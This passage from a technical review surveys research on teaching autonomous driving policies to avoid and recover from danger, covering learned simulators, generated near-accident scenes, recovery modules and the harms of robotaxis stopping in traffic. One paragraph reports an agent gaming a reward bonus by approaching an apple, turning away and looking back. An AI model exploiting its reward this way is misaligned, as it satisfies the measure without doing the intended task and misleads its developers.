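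The simulator still needed examples of driving on grass, so Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 600 drives on the original track, most of them safe but some deliberately unsafe. For real vehicles, they suggest using recordings of past failures or staging mild ones, such as a car stopping gently against a foam barrier. Their human explorer therefore takes some real-world risk so that a person can later take much larger risks in the simulator.

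### Staying away from an edge and getting back from it

The 2022 study measured how often the agent fell, but not how well it recovered from danger. An agent that never went near the edge would have had the same safety score as one that repeatedly walked up to it and turned back. In the cliff-edge arenas, the agent always started facing the centre of the platform. The study never started it in a bad position to see whether it could get out, which Bansal and colleagues did test with their displaced starts.

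The method may have taught some recovery anyway. The contractors were told to go to the edges, so their recordings should include the walk back. The planner also adds up predicted rewards over 100 steps, so it should prefer a path that leaves the danger zone to one that stays in it. But every path it considers consists of turning in one direction for a while and then walking forwards, so an agent facing the drop can never choose to back away.

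The ratings would cause more trouble in traffic. Contractors gave the lowest score both for being too close to the edge and for falling off it, and the instructions forbade intermediate scores. In a near-accident, the choice is often between a bad outcome and a worse one. For the car 25 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, for instance, braking only softens the impact. If every option gets the lowest score, the planner won't favor braking over the alternatives.

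Another difficulty is that the 2022 reward model rated one image at a time. Rahtz and colleagues came to regret this because a single image cannot show that an apple has just disappeared. Nor can it show a car's speed, a limit that ALVINN shared. This seems fixable, since the 2019 reward model for Car Racing also received the simulator's memory of earlier images.

Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022), in *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, make the difference between avoidance and recovery easy to see in mathematical form. They hold that nobody should ask demonstrators to risk injury to provide examples of danger, so they use states that a vehicle must pass through before it reaches danger. A network learns a function h(s) that is positive in safe states and negative in these borderline ones. Training then penalises the policy unless

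(h(s′) − h(s)) / Δt + k · h(s) ≥ 0,

where s′ is the state a short time Δt after s and k is a positive constant. Suppose that h is the distance in metres to the borderline zone and k is 1 per second. A car 10 m away may then approach at up to 10 m/s, but a car 2 m away may approach at only 2 m/s.

In simulation, the rule lowered the collision rate from 58% to 49% for a racing car among eight moving obstacles, and from 61% to 31% for a drone. But the penalty applies only where h is zero or more, so it has no effect on what the car does once inside the borderline zone. The rule therefore trains the policy in avoidance, while recovery depends on the rest of its training. Yang and colleagues generated the borderline states with a program, but expect that people could supply them safely.

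### When danger gives no warning

Both methods need such borderline states to exist. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there are almost no states between a safe grip and a broken cup. They suggest practising with plastic cups, in the hope that what the robot learns will also apply to porcelain ones.

Driving includes both kinds of danger. A car drifting towards the edge of its lane passes through half a metre or more of positions that a driver can visit safely and a rater can mark as too close. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may leave no such margin. The car was in an ordinary position a moment earlier, and rating every parked van as an emergency would be useless. The simulator has to predict that the pedestrian might step out, but recordings of safe driving contain few examples of pedestrians doing so.

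*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) provides some direct evidence on this point. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave learned simulators an image from half a second before a real crash and the path the car then took. Two existing simulators, trained on ordinary driving, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of 100 scenes. In the others, the car stopped when it should have kept going, the gap stayed the same, or the other vehicle swerved or vanished. A new simulator that had also trained on accident videos generated the collision in 86% of scenes. It generated a false collision in 8% of uneventful clips from the same collection.

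Some of that gap may have other causes. The new simulator's training also gave extra weight to the parts of the image containing other road users, and its accident videos came from the same collection as the test scenes. Still, *ReSim* (2025) also reports that simulators trained only on expert driving produce safe but inaccurate futures, and it adds examples of poor driving from a conventional simulator to the training data.

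This limits how far the result of the safe-only test applies to roads. A platform's edge doesn't move, so a simulator trained without any falls can still show the agent getting too close to it. If a driving simulator makes the other car vanish, the person rating the clip sees nothing wrong and gives it a good score. The reward model then learns to reward driving on.

### Nobody could certify the result

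Engineers could check an agent by running it in the learned simulator before letting it into the real world, but Rahtz and colleagues say that their simulators were not good enough for this. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours. The reward also had a flaw. To make the agent eat the apples and not just stand beside them, the researchers had added a bonus for when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes collected this bonus by approaching an apple, turning sharply away and looking back.

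They eventually chose the settings for their reward models by seeing which agents did best in the actual arena, and they acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world task. For a car, this method would mean letting several unproven policies drive to compare them. The published count of training violations covers only the contractors' mistakes, so it leaves out any falls in these trials.

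The planner was also slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines for each 15-second episode. It carried out 50 steps, or about 0.8 seconds of movement, before taking a new observation. A car at 20 m/s would travel nearly 17 m in that time.

### The recoveries that safe explorers can record

Better simulators and faster computers could remove some of these limits, but the data would still come only from places where the explorers went. Safe exploration can teach an agent to return from any position that a person can visit and leave at little risk, such as the side of a lane on an empty road. Pomerleau's shifted images cover much the same positions, but safe exploration also records the vehicle's real response. It can also teach the agent to stay well away from places that the explorers approached but did not enter.

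Hard manoeuvres are different because the vehicle itself behaves differently. Suppose the explorers never brake harder than 3 m/s². Their recordings show that the car can stop from 20 m/s within 67 m, but not whether the road would allow braking at 7 m/s², which would stop the car within 29 m, or whether the car would start to slide. If an obstacle appears 40 m ahead, the simulator has to predict the effect of hard braking without any recordings of it, and the choice between braking and swerving depends on that prediction.

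Rahtz and colleagues recognise this problem in helicopter flight. Few people can fly a helicopter safely, and during aerobatics the aircraft responds in ways that ordinary flight never reveals. The researchers conclude that exploration would not be enough and that somebody would have to demonstrate the manoeuvres. A radio-controlled helicopter learned aerobatics from such demonstrations in 2010. Only exceptional pilots had been able to perform these manoeuvres before then, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field.

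One round of demonstrations may not be enough either. In simulated helicopter tests, *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) compares DAgger with a method that uses the expert only in the first round. That method improved a little, but then the lack of further demonstrations held it back. For a car, further demonstrations would mean a trained driver returning to a skid pan several times, as the policy improves, to record new slides and the steering that ends them.

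## Near-accidents generated from ordinary recordings: two studies of 2026

A policy can practise an emergency that nobody has driven if a computer generates both the danger and the escape. Waymo's bent paths did part of this, but the other road users still moved as recorded. Two studies from 2026 also generate the conflict, without putting anyone at risk. One adds a car on a collision course to a recording of an ordinary drive. The other takes a policy trained on recordings of ordinary driving, runs it in a simulator until it gets into danger, and then computes an escape.

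### Adding a car on a collision course

*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) starts with nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city drives. It rebuilds each scene as an editable 3D model using Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a great many small, blurred ellipsoids. A program adjusts each ellipsoid's position, size, orientation, colour and opacity until pictures of the model match the camera images. The program can then draw the scene from new viewpoints. The ellipsoids that make up a vehicle form a separate object, so the program can drive a recorded car somewhere else.

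Because the model has depth, trees and cars don't lean over as they did in Pomerleau's and NVIDIA's shifted images. But it has gaps where the cameras filmed nothing, such as the far side of a passing car. So the program checks which of eight directions the cameras filmed each car from, and uses only cars it can show from the angles it needs. A neural network then repairs most of the remaining holes and smears.

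To create the conflict, the program chooses a point that the recorded car reaches 5 to 15 seconds later, and a starting place on the road from which another car, driving at 15 to 30 km/h, could reach that point in time. A search algorithm called Hybrid A* looks for a path between the two that a car could steer, and the program times the other car to arrive at the same moment as the recorded one. A policy that copies the human's recorded path will now crash. If the search finds no such path, the program can place a stationary car in the way instead.

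The program also computes the correct response, either a swerve that leaves the recorded path about 25 m before the meeting point and rejoins it afterwards, or a stop that begins about 15 m before that point. A car braking at 7 m/s² can stop within 15 m from speeds up to 52 km/h. Stopping does not help against an oncoming car, so the program discards head-on scenes if it can't find a swerve.

In 1,060 attempts on 53 recorded scenes, the program found 979 workable collision courses. It selected 259 of these for variety, and 188 passed the quality checks, which included human review for faults the software had missed. Accepted scenes took about 20 minutes of computing each on average, mostly to rebuild the original scene.

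### One policy improved much more than the other

Theocharous and colleagues used 100 of these scenes, mixed with 100 ordinary ones, to retrain two published driving policies, UniAD and SparseDrive. They updated only the parts that predict motion and plan a path, leaving object recognition unchanged. They then ran each policy 2,000 times in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that places cars on a collision course in rebuilt nuScenes scenes. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

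| Policy | Head-on | Stationary car | From the side | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, retrained | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, extra templates only | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
| SparseDrive, extra templates and retrained | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |

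SparseDrive plans by choosing one of 18 path templates and adjusting it. The researchers added nine more, taken from the computed escapes. The new templates alone made the policy slightly worse, so the improvement came from training on the generated scenes. The retrained policy still crashed in half of the head-on runs. The 28.2% figure may make the policy look slightly better than it is, because the researchers kept the version that did best in closed-loop driving, and NeuroNCAP is the only closed-loop test they report.

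UniAD hardly improved, although it had learned to match the computed escapes closely. On 20 generated scenes outside its training set, its average error three seconds ahead fell from 16.8 m to 2.0 m. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that SparseDrive's templates made evasive manoeuvres easier to learn, but they did not test this.

Some of UniAD's apparent improvement probably had little to do with evasion. Before retraining, its plans were already 7.2 m off after one second. Failing to brake at 7 m/s² would explain only 3.5 m of that error. Something else about the generated data must have made the original policy's plans worse, and retraining may mainly have fixed that.

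SparseDrive improved in emergencies but got somewhat worse at ordinary driving. On unaltered nuScenes recordings, the average distance between its planned position three seconds ahead and the human driver's rose from 0.95 m to 1.62 m. The share of plans that overlapped another road user rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. UniAD's figures barely changed. A plan can differ from the human's and still be safe, and the study has no closed-loop test of ordinary driving that would show how much the difference matters.

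### Working backwards from the policy's own crashes

CriticalScenes chooses dangerous situations without considering which ones the policy handles badly. In 2019, Li and colleagues took the alternative approach with ADAPS, letting the policy crash in a simulator and then looking for what it should have done. After a crash, a program goes back along the car's track to find the last moment at which a collision-free path still existed and the first at which the danger was noticeable. It then computes escapes from the car's positions between those two moments.

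On a straight road, the policy got around an obstacle in none of 50 runs before training on one such accident and in all 50 afterward. The skill did not carry over to a curved road, where the policy still failed all 50 runs. After the researchers added an accident from that road to the training, it succeeded every time.

In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the Technical University of Berlin apply the idea to a much more capable policy and a wide range of traffic. They start with SimLingo, a camera-based policy trained on recordings of a program driving in the CARLA simulator. Those recordings contain few near-accidents, but SimLingo gets into many when it drives. Of the 68 failures the researchers analysed, 53 were collisions. As in the original DAgger loop, the policy drives and an expert supplies the right answers.

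The usual expert in this kind of research is a program called PDM-Lite, which is given the position of every road user. It follows a fixed route and responds to danger by braking fully. Zhong and colleagues found that 45% of its plans at moments in the last second before a crash would still have led to a collision, so a policy trained on its plans would learn from many that fail.

Their own expert searches over both path and speed. It shifts the path sideways in steps of 20 cm, up to 3 m, away from the direction the other road user is moving. At junctions, where stopping may leave the car in the way, it also tries slowing to half or a quarter of its current speed. A simple model of the car predicts the next two seconds for each combination, and the expert considers only plans that avoid a collision and stay within the permitted lanes. With this search, the share of plans that still led to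 a collision fell from 45% to 31%.

### Taking over while there is still a way out

The expert's search also determines when it takes over. When a crash looks likely, the program first checks whether full braking on the planned path would prevent it:

- If braking is enough, the policy stays in control, because it may still brake by itself.
- If braking is not enough but the search finds an escape, the expert takes over, and the computer records the next two seconds. This happens when the predicted collision is less than a second away, or up to 1.5 seconds away if repeated checks agree.
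- If the search finds no escape and less than a second remains, the car brakes fully.

Recordings from this run that contain a collision do not go into the training data. In a separate run, the policy drives until it crashes or breaks a traffic rule. The expert works out what the policy should have done at each moment of the preceding two seconds, and demonstrates how to continue afterwards. If the other vehicle was outside the camera's view, the program discards the moments before the crash, since the policy could not have learned to react to something it couldn't see.

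The search for an escape matters because imitation learning requires a correct action to copy. If every available action ends in a crash, the expert's action still becomes the label, and the policy learns to repeat an action that fails. The mistake that should be corrected usually happened earlier, as Zhou and colleagues found with robotaxi takeovers.

The expert found an escape in 95% of situations between 1.6 and 2 seconds before a crash, but in only 58% of those in the last 0.4 seconds. When the researchers delayed each takeover by 0.3 seconds, the share of takeovers that ended in a collision with the road user concerned rose from 11% to 28%. Taking over earlier than the rule specified did not clearly help.

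In the crashes that the rule caught within the last two seconds, it first signaled a takeover a median of 0.72 seconds before impact, which is too late for any safety driver. The method can let the policy get closer to a crash than HG-DAgger can, but only because the expert is a program and the crashes are simulated.

"Unsolvable" here means that the search found no escape, though one may still exist. As a precaution, the program treats every vehicle as larger than it is. In situations labeled unsolvable, full braking still avoided the other road user about 83% of the time.

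### Braking and steering together

Zhong and colleagues give an example of a car merging into slow traffic. As the car prepares to change lanes, PDM-Lite predicts a collision and brakes fully but keeps to the planned path, and the car hits another vehicle.

In the same scenario, the new expert brakes and shifts the path sideways. The first shift is too small, so the expert plans a larger one. Between the two plans, the predicted time to collision rises from 0.4 to 1.0 seconds, and the car stops without touching anything. With the extra time, braking at 7 m/s² would slow a car by 25 km/h before the predicted collision, rather than 10 km/h.

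In the example, the expert has exact knowledge of the vehicles in view. The retrained policy has to produce a similar manoeuvre from a camera image.

### Results after retraining

The two runs produced about 51,000 examples, which the researchers mixed with some of the original training data. They tested the retrained policy on CARLA routes it had not trained on. The driving score in the table is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and other violations.

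| Closed-loop test | Measure | SimLingo | After RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, short routes | Driving score | 85 | 90 |
| Bench2Drive, short routes | Successful drives | 67% | 73% |
| Longest6 v2, long routes | Driving score | 22 | 45 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar kinds of scene | Successful drives | 79% | 80% |
| Fail2Drive, new kinds of scene | Successful drives | 55% | 63% |

The timing of the takeovers contributed a good deal. Without the recordings from the early-takeover run, the success rate on Bench2Drive fell by 7.7 percentage points. Part of that drop could have come from having less data, so the researchers also trained on an equally small sample from both runs, and the rate fell by only 1.5 points.

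The new policy was not better everywhere. In a group of Fail2Drive scenes that includes road works and obstacles the car can safely pass, its combined score fell from 87 to 81. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the policy had become too cautious around road works and ran out of time. When a wall blocked the road, a situation new to the policy, it succeeded in only 20% of drives.

### Do the generated drivers behave like people?

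In CriticalScenes, the added car follows its collision course whatever the policy does, and the rest of the traffic repeats its recorded movements. RoG-DAgger's predictions assume that other road users will keep their controls unchanged for the next two seconds. In a real near-accident, the other driver often reacts too, and may swerve towards the same gap as the self-driving car. A policy trained only against drivers who never react could learn to rely on a gap that a real driver would also choose.

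Other developers are building simulated traffic that responds to the self-driving car. *Apollo World* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, predicts each road user's next move from its past movements, the road and what the self-driving car is doing. *World Engine* (2026) also uses a learned model of traffic. According to OpenDriveLab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, it is a joint project with Huawei and the Shanghai Innovation Institute. *World Engine* finds recordings in which the driving policy would have crashed, rebuilds them with Gaussian splatting and generates up to hundreds of variations of each. It then trains the policy in these variations by reinforcement learning.

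World Engine can generate more dangerous variations by nudging its traffic model towards a collision at each step. The harder it pushes, the less the behaviour reflects what the model learned about real traffic. Waabi's *Conditional Flow VAE for Safety Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* describes a way to control how hard to push, by moving gradually from ordinary to dangerous behaviour while keeping each step plausible. But few recordings show what people do in the last second before a crash, so it's hard to check whether the generated behaviour is realistic when it matters most. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also warns that simulated data need careful calibration to keep behaviour realistic.

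### Could a real car follow the computed path?

Whether a car can follow a given path depends on its speed and the road surface. Suppose a car has to move 2 m sideways within the 25 m that CriticalScenes allows for a swerve. If it accelerates sideways for half of the available time t and slows its sideways movement for the other half, the acceleration it needs is

a = 4 × 2 / t².

At 10 m/s, the car has 2.5 seconds and needs a gentle acceleration of about 1.3 m/s². At 20 m/s, it has 1.25 seconds and needs 5.1 m/s², which is possible on a dry road but far more than packed snow allows. Theocharous and colleagues acknowledge that Hybrid A* finds paths that a car could steer but does not fully model how the vehicle moves.

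RoG-DAgger uses a similarly simple model, which represents the car as one front wheel and one rear wheel. In CARLA, which simulates the car's motion in more detail, 11% of the takeovers that the program had classed as solvable ended in a collision with the road user concerned. Possible reasons include the car's body swaying in sharp turns and fixed obstacles that the expert does not account for. The rate could be higher on a real road, with worn tyres or wet leaves.

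### From the simulator to the road

CriticalScenes renders its training scenes with different software from that used by NeuroNCAP for testing. This guards against the kind of distortion, shared by training and test images, that misled NVIDIA's PilotNet team. But both sets of scenes come from nuScenes, so the result doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to other cities or cameras. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) also reports fewer collisions after closed-loop training in a learned simulator. Its tests were also simulated, and used scenes from the same collection as the training.

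Waymo (2026), in presenting its own learned simulator, points out that the images in rebuilt scenes also break down when the car strays too far from the recorded route. Waymo's simulator generates the scene instead of rebuilding it. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied set of videos, so it can show things that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. In one example, the simulation begins with a real drive and continues with generated images as the car evades a vehicle going the wrong way. Waymo gives no figures for how much practice in the simulator improves driving on real roads.

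NVIDIA tested how well its learned simulator, OmniDreams, evaluates driving policies by running four policies both in it and in a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes. The policies ranked in the same order in both. This agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with real driving would be.

NVIDIA also turned OmniDreams into a driving policy, which collided in 4.2% of simulated scenes, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5. Nearly all of the improvement was in rear collisions, while frontal ones fell only from 1.0% to 0.9%. Average rates like these are a poor guide to performance in dangerous situations. *OpenLongTail* (2026) used the same AlpaSim simulator but chose rare scenes, such as road works and complex junctions, and Alpamayo 1.5 collided in 61% of them.

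The British company Wayve makes a stronger claim for its simulator, GAIA-3, which can generate dangerous variations of a scene. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says early studies show that simulated tests closely mirror real driving. This is the right comparison, but it is much harder to make for near-accidents than for ordinary driving, because there are few real examples to compare with.

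World Engine comes closest to showing an improvement on the road. Its developers applied it to a production driving system that had already trained on more than 80,000 hours of recordings. In a test with over 10,000 simulated scenarios, collisions fell by up to 45.5%. The retrained policy then drove 200 km on real roads without a takeover. However, a policy that needs a takeover every 67 km on average would have a 5% chance of completing 200 km without one. The drive is therefore weak evidence about takeovers and almost no evidence about crashes, which are far rarer.

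A better road test would include near-accidents, which researchers can stage without putting a pedestrian in danger. For *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, the team in Wisconsin moved a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the path of a research van while a safety operator drove the van slowly along a controlled route. They used the recordings to test whether their learned simulator could help choose the safer of several possible paths. They had not trained the simulator on any images from the van, but they report that it could still help make this choice. However, the simulator never controlled the van, and the dummy couldn't jump back from the van as a pedestrian might.

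## Does recovery training make driving safer? Results of 2026 that cut both ways

Training on generated near-accidents made several policies crash less in simulation, which fits the common claim that a driving agent must learn to recover. But studies from 2026 give reasons to question three assumptions behind that claim: that the ability to recover makes a car safer overall, that the car can get this ability only from examples of recovery, and that it couldn't simply stop instead.

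### A recovery module that led to more crashes

*CRRL* (Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen, 2026) adds a recovery module to a policy that learned to drive in the CARLA simulator by reinforcement learning. Without it, the policy often got stuck and spent 27% to 67% of its time at a standstill, depending on the road. The module is a set of hand-written rules that takes over when the car has hit something, left the road or barely moved for more than 50 time steps. It mostly gets a stuck car moving again at walking pace, which is a different skill from escaping a near-accident.

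The module picks from a short list of actions that depends on the car's speed. Below 1 km/h, the list has six actions, three for reversing and three for creeping forward. The simple version of the module tries them in turn, regardless of what is in the way. It hands control back once the car exceeds 5 km/h, or after 30 steps.

Fatima and colleagues tested the original policy with and without this module. They also retrained the policy with recovery switched on, so that the policy could learn to drive alongside the module. Each version made 20 runs on a straight road with an oncoming car, 20 at a roundabout and 20 at a T-junction. The collision counts for the two versions with the module are calculated from the percentages and net rewards in the paper.

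| Scenario | Measure | Original policy | Original policy with module | Retrained policy with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | Time stalled | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Straight road | Collisions per run | 0.85 | 3.7 | 3.95 |
| Roundabout | Time stalled | 36% | 24% | 25% |
| Roundabout | Collisions per run | 0.75 | 5.35 | 5.3 |
| T-junction | Time stalled | 67% | 59% | 33% |
| T-junction | Collisions per run | 1.0 | 0.95 | 2.55 |

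The retrained policy with the module had 155% more collisions than the original policy at the T-junction, 365% more on the straight road and 607% more at the roundabout. It stalled less at the roundabout and the T-junction but more on the straight road.

Fatima and colleagues attribute most of the extra collisions to the recovery manoeuvres, not to the retrained policy. The figures support this for the straight road and the roundabout, where adding the module to the unchanged policy caused about as many extra collisions. At the T-junction it caused none, but the unchanged policy with the module covered only 9 m per run there and had few chances to hit anything. Crashes during the manoeuvres are unsurprising because the simple module never checks for obstacles before it reverses. A more careful version used a statistical model fitted to driving logs to choose the action with the lowest estimated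 collision risk. It halved the collisions at the T-junction but did not reduce them elsewhere.

Some of the increase may come from how collisions were counted. A collision can end a run, and the original policy never averaged more than one collision per run. A car with the module backs away, keeps driving and may crash again. The share of runs with at least one collision would be a fairer measure.

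The penalty for crashing was also fairly small in the reward used for retraining. A collision subtracts 20 points, while each step of recovery at more than 3 km/h adds 1 point, on top of the ordinary reward for speed. A recovery can last thirty steps, and twenty steps above that speed are enough to offset a crash.

To weigh progress against safety, Fatima and colleagues take the change in total reward and subtract 20 points for every extra collision. By this measure, the retrained policy with the module did worse than the original on the straight road and at the roundabout, but 13 points better at the T-junction. With a penalty of 29 points instead of 20, the T-junction result would also be negative. They acknowledge that other penalties could change the ranking, and they consider the collision counts far too high for a real car.

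The retrained policy did drive further than the original with the same module in all three scenarios, without a statistically significant rise in collisions. The original policy tended to repeat whatever had got it stuck as soon as it regained control. A recovery system may therefore work worse when it is added to a finished policy than when the policy has trained with it.

### Recovery without examples of recovery

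In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Jordy Kieto used behavioural cloning to train a small policy on 448 half-minute drives by the simulator's autopilot, about 3.3 hours in all. Each drive began with the car shifted sideways by at most 25 cm and turned by at most 3°. The policy then drove on its own on empty roads for hours without a collision. It sometimes left the lane or the road, but steered back and continued along its route.

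Kieto checked that the training data contained no recovery drives and no DAgger recordings. The project recorded its first recovery drives a week after training this policy. If the result holds up, a policy can learn to return from large drifts without anyone showing it how, which would fit the theory that cloning is sometimes enough.

There are reasons for caution. Waymo's policy trained by imitation alone never recovered from a displaced start, and comma.ai's cloned policy seldom did. Kieto's policy also had unusual help. Besides images and laser measurements, it received 25 points along the centre of the lane, calculated from a perfect map and the car's exact position. If the car is 2 m too far left, those points lie to its right, and steering towards them works much as it does for an error of 20 cm. Access to the route can't be the whole explanation, since the drawings given to Waymo's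 policy showed it too. The small offsets at the start of each drive may also have taught Kieto's policy to correct itself.

Kieto calls the recoveries a qualitative observation and does not claim that the policy recovers reliably. The proposed test would start the car 1, 2 or 3 m to either side of the lane centre, turned by 0°, 15° or 30°, and measure how often and how quickly it recovers. Three metres is nearly a lane width and 12 times the largest offset in the training data.

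A second proposed test would check more directly whether policies must be trained on recovery data. It would compare a policy trained without any starting offsets, one trained with the present small offsets, and one trained with dedicated recovery drives. If the third recovers no better than the other two, recovery data is unnecessary for this kind of driving. Kieto has not yet run either test, and both use empty roads, so neither would cover near-accidents.

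### Building the escape from geometry

A car may not need to learn its escape manoeuvres. *AutoAgent0* (2026), from a team at UCLA, Carnegie Mellon, UT Dallas and Stanford, describes software that supervises an existing driving policy without retraining it. The software has a list of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing with the wheel turned, making a three-point turn and borrowing the next lane to pass an obstacle. Once the software has chosen a distance and a speed, formulas turn the manoeuvre into a path.

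Before the car follows any path, whether from the policy or from the list, a rule-based program scores it:

score = C · D · P · (5T + 5E + 2K) / 12.

- C is 0 if the program predicts a collision within about 1.5 seconds, or 3 seconds for a pedestrian, and otherwise 1.
- D is 1 if the path ends in a lane, 0.5 on the shoulder and 0 off the road.
- T is 0 if the path would bring the car too close in time to a collision, and otherwise 1. P is 0 if T fails because of a pedestrian.
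- E measures progress along the route, from 0 to 1.
- K is 1 if the path ends near the centre of a lane, and otherwise 0.

A path needs a score of at least 0.43 to pass. If all the policy's own paths fail, a vision-language model, a general AI model that can interpret images, uses the front camera image to pick a manoeuvre. The software then tries that manoeuvre at various distances and speeds. If every version fails, the model receives the reasons and picks again, for up to three calls in total. If the third choice also fails, the car brakes.

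The team tested this on Fail2Drive, the CARLA benchmark that Zhong and colleagues also used. The share of successful drives rose from 32% to 69% for UniAD, from 63% to 83% for SparseDriveV2 and from 85% to 90% for a stronger policy, BridgeDrive. On NavSafe-∞, a benchmark with photorealistic scenes, SparseDriveV2 improved from 49% to 64%, but the ride became rougher.

The team also added the parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2 on Fail2Drive:

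| Version | Successful drives | Collisions per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Rejects bad paths and brakes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Also corrects errors in detecting objects | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Also uses recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Most of the safety gain came from rejecting bad paths and braking. Adding recovery manoeuvres nearly tripled the collisions, though the total was still a third of the original policy's. Over the benchmark's 200 routes, recovery added about 19 successful drives and 19 collisions. Choosing manoeuvres at random led to even more collisions, 0.210 per drive, and slightly fewer successes than braking alone.

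The failures show how much recovery depends on understanding the scene. In one drive, a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to get past a vehicle blocking the road. It crept forward, swerved left and crept forward again, misjudging both how the other vehicle was moving and which side was free. The car collided and ran out of time with 73% of the route complete. With Claude Opus 5, the model used in the main tests, the car failed to get past on the right, reversed to make room and then succeeded. In tight spaces, the list may contain no manoeuvre that fits, and the car then stays where it is.

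The simulation also pauses while the model decides, which took a median of 4.2 seconds. A real car at 10 m/s would travel 42 m in that time. The method can get a slow or stopped car past an obstacle, but the tests don't show that it could prevent an imminent crash. The team makes the same point and calls for a separate, faster safety system to run alongside it.

None of these manoeuvres required a recording of anyone recovering from danger. The software still relies on learned perception, including extra detectors for pedestrians and obstacles that the team trained on about 4,350 simulated frames. When the simulator supplied the exact position of everything nearby, the success rate rose to 90%. For this kind of recovery, better perception may help more than additional examples of recovery.

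### Stopping instead

The *minimal risk condition* is the stable, usually stopped, state that an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue safely. Reaching it takes little more than braking and perhaps pulling over. In the AutoAgent0 tests, the version that combined braking with better detection had the fewest collisions, but a collision count doesn't measure the harm that a stopped car does to everyone else.

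*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such harm. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a mass shooting and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers steered it away. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not clear the road. During a storm in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

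These cases show that stopping can cause serious harm, but not how often it does. Tandon and colleagues describe their table of 11 incidents as a small sample. Several of the incidents, including one in which a car drove away from police officers during a traffic stop, involve no minimal risk condition. The reports also can't show how many crashes stopping prevented.

A car that stops to avoid one danger can also create another by forcing other drivers to swerve or brake. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other cars had to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake or a fire. On a motorway, a driver who approaches a stopped car at 30 m/s, reacts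 in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 109 m to stop.

Even the manoeuvre that leads to the stop can injure someone. After a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi braked hard but hit her too. It then tried to reach a minimal risk condition without detecting that she was underneath, and dragged her along the road.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available, which may still be unacceptably dangerous. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to enter one, from a failed sensor to sudden ice. What to do next depends on the reason and the place. A car with a fault in a motorway lane might try to reach the hard shoulder, but on the way it could swerve into the next lane or lose its connection to the remote operator. The operator may have to choose between two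 unacceptable options, and Kröger and Brettin find that existing rules give little guidance on how to choose. They suggest that perhaps a car shouldn't drive where it couldn't stop at an acceptable risk.

American regulators have begun to respond to self-driving cars blocking emergency vehicles. The federal road safety agency identified a pattern of such cases and demanded a solution from manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). Texas will require emergency response plans (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*). California will penalise companies whose cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes, which is a long delay in an emergency (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

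A car therefore needs some way to get moving again after it stops. It could use a learned manoeuvre, a manoeuvre from a list like AutoAgent0's, or help from a remote operator. In the last second before a crash, it can be too late to stop, and the results from generated near-accidents are evidence that training can help in those cases.

### Does a car that can recover take more risks?

People sometimes drive faster when they trust their brakes. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could develop a similar habit if its reward makes it worthwhile. Suppose that passing close to a parked car earns 1 extra point, a crash costs 20, and the policy recovers from a fraction r of the dangerous situations it gets into. If p is the chance that a close pass turns dangerous, passing close pays off when

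1 > 20 · p · (1 − r).

A policy that can't recover should accept a p of up to 5%, while one that recovers nine times out of ten should accept up to 50%. The chance of a crash at the limit is 5% in both cases, so the policy with better recovery would drive closer without being any safer. A cloned policy has no incentive to do this because it isn't rewarded for progress.

None of the three studies directly measured whether recovery makes a policy bolder. The clearest sign that it can comes from the EGPO and HACO learners that provoked takeovers, though they relied on a supervisor to rescue them, not on their own skill.

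Fatima and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. With the same simple module, the retrained policy needed 7.4 recoveries per run on the straight road, compared with 10.3 for the original policy, and 8.7 at the T-junction, compared with 12.7. At the roundabout both needed about five, but the retrained policy drove 45% further. Training with a rescue available did not make this policy trigger rescues more often. But the module reacts only to collisions, stalls and leaving the road, so these counts don't include near misses.

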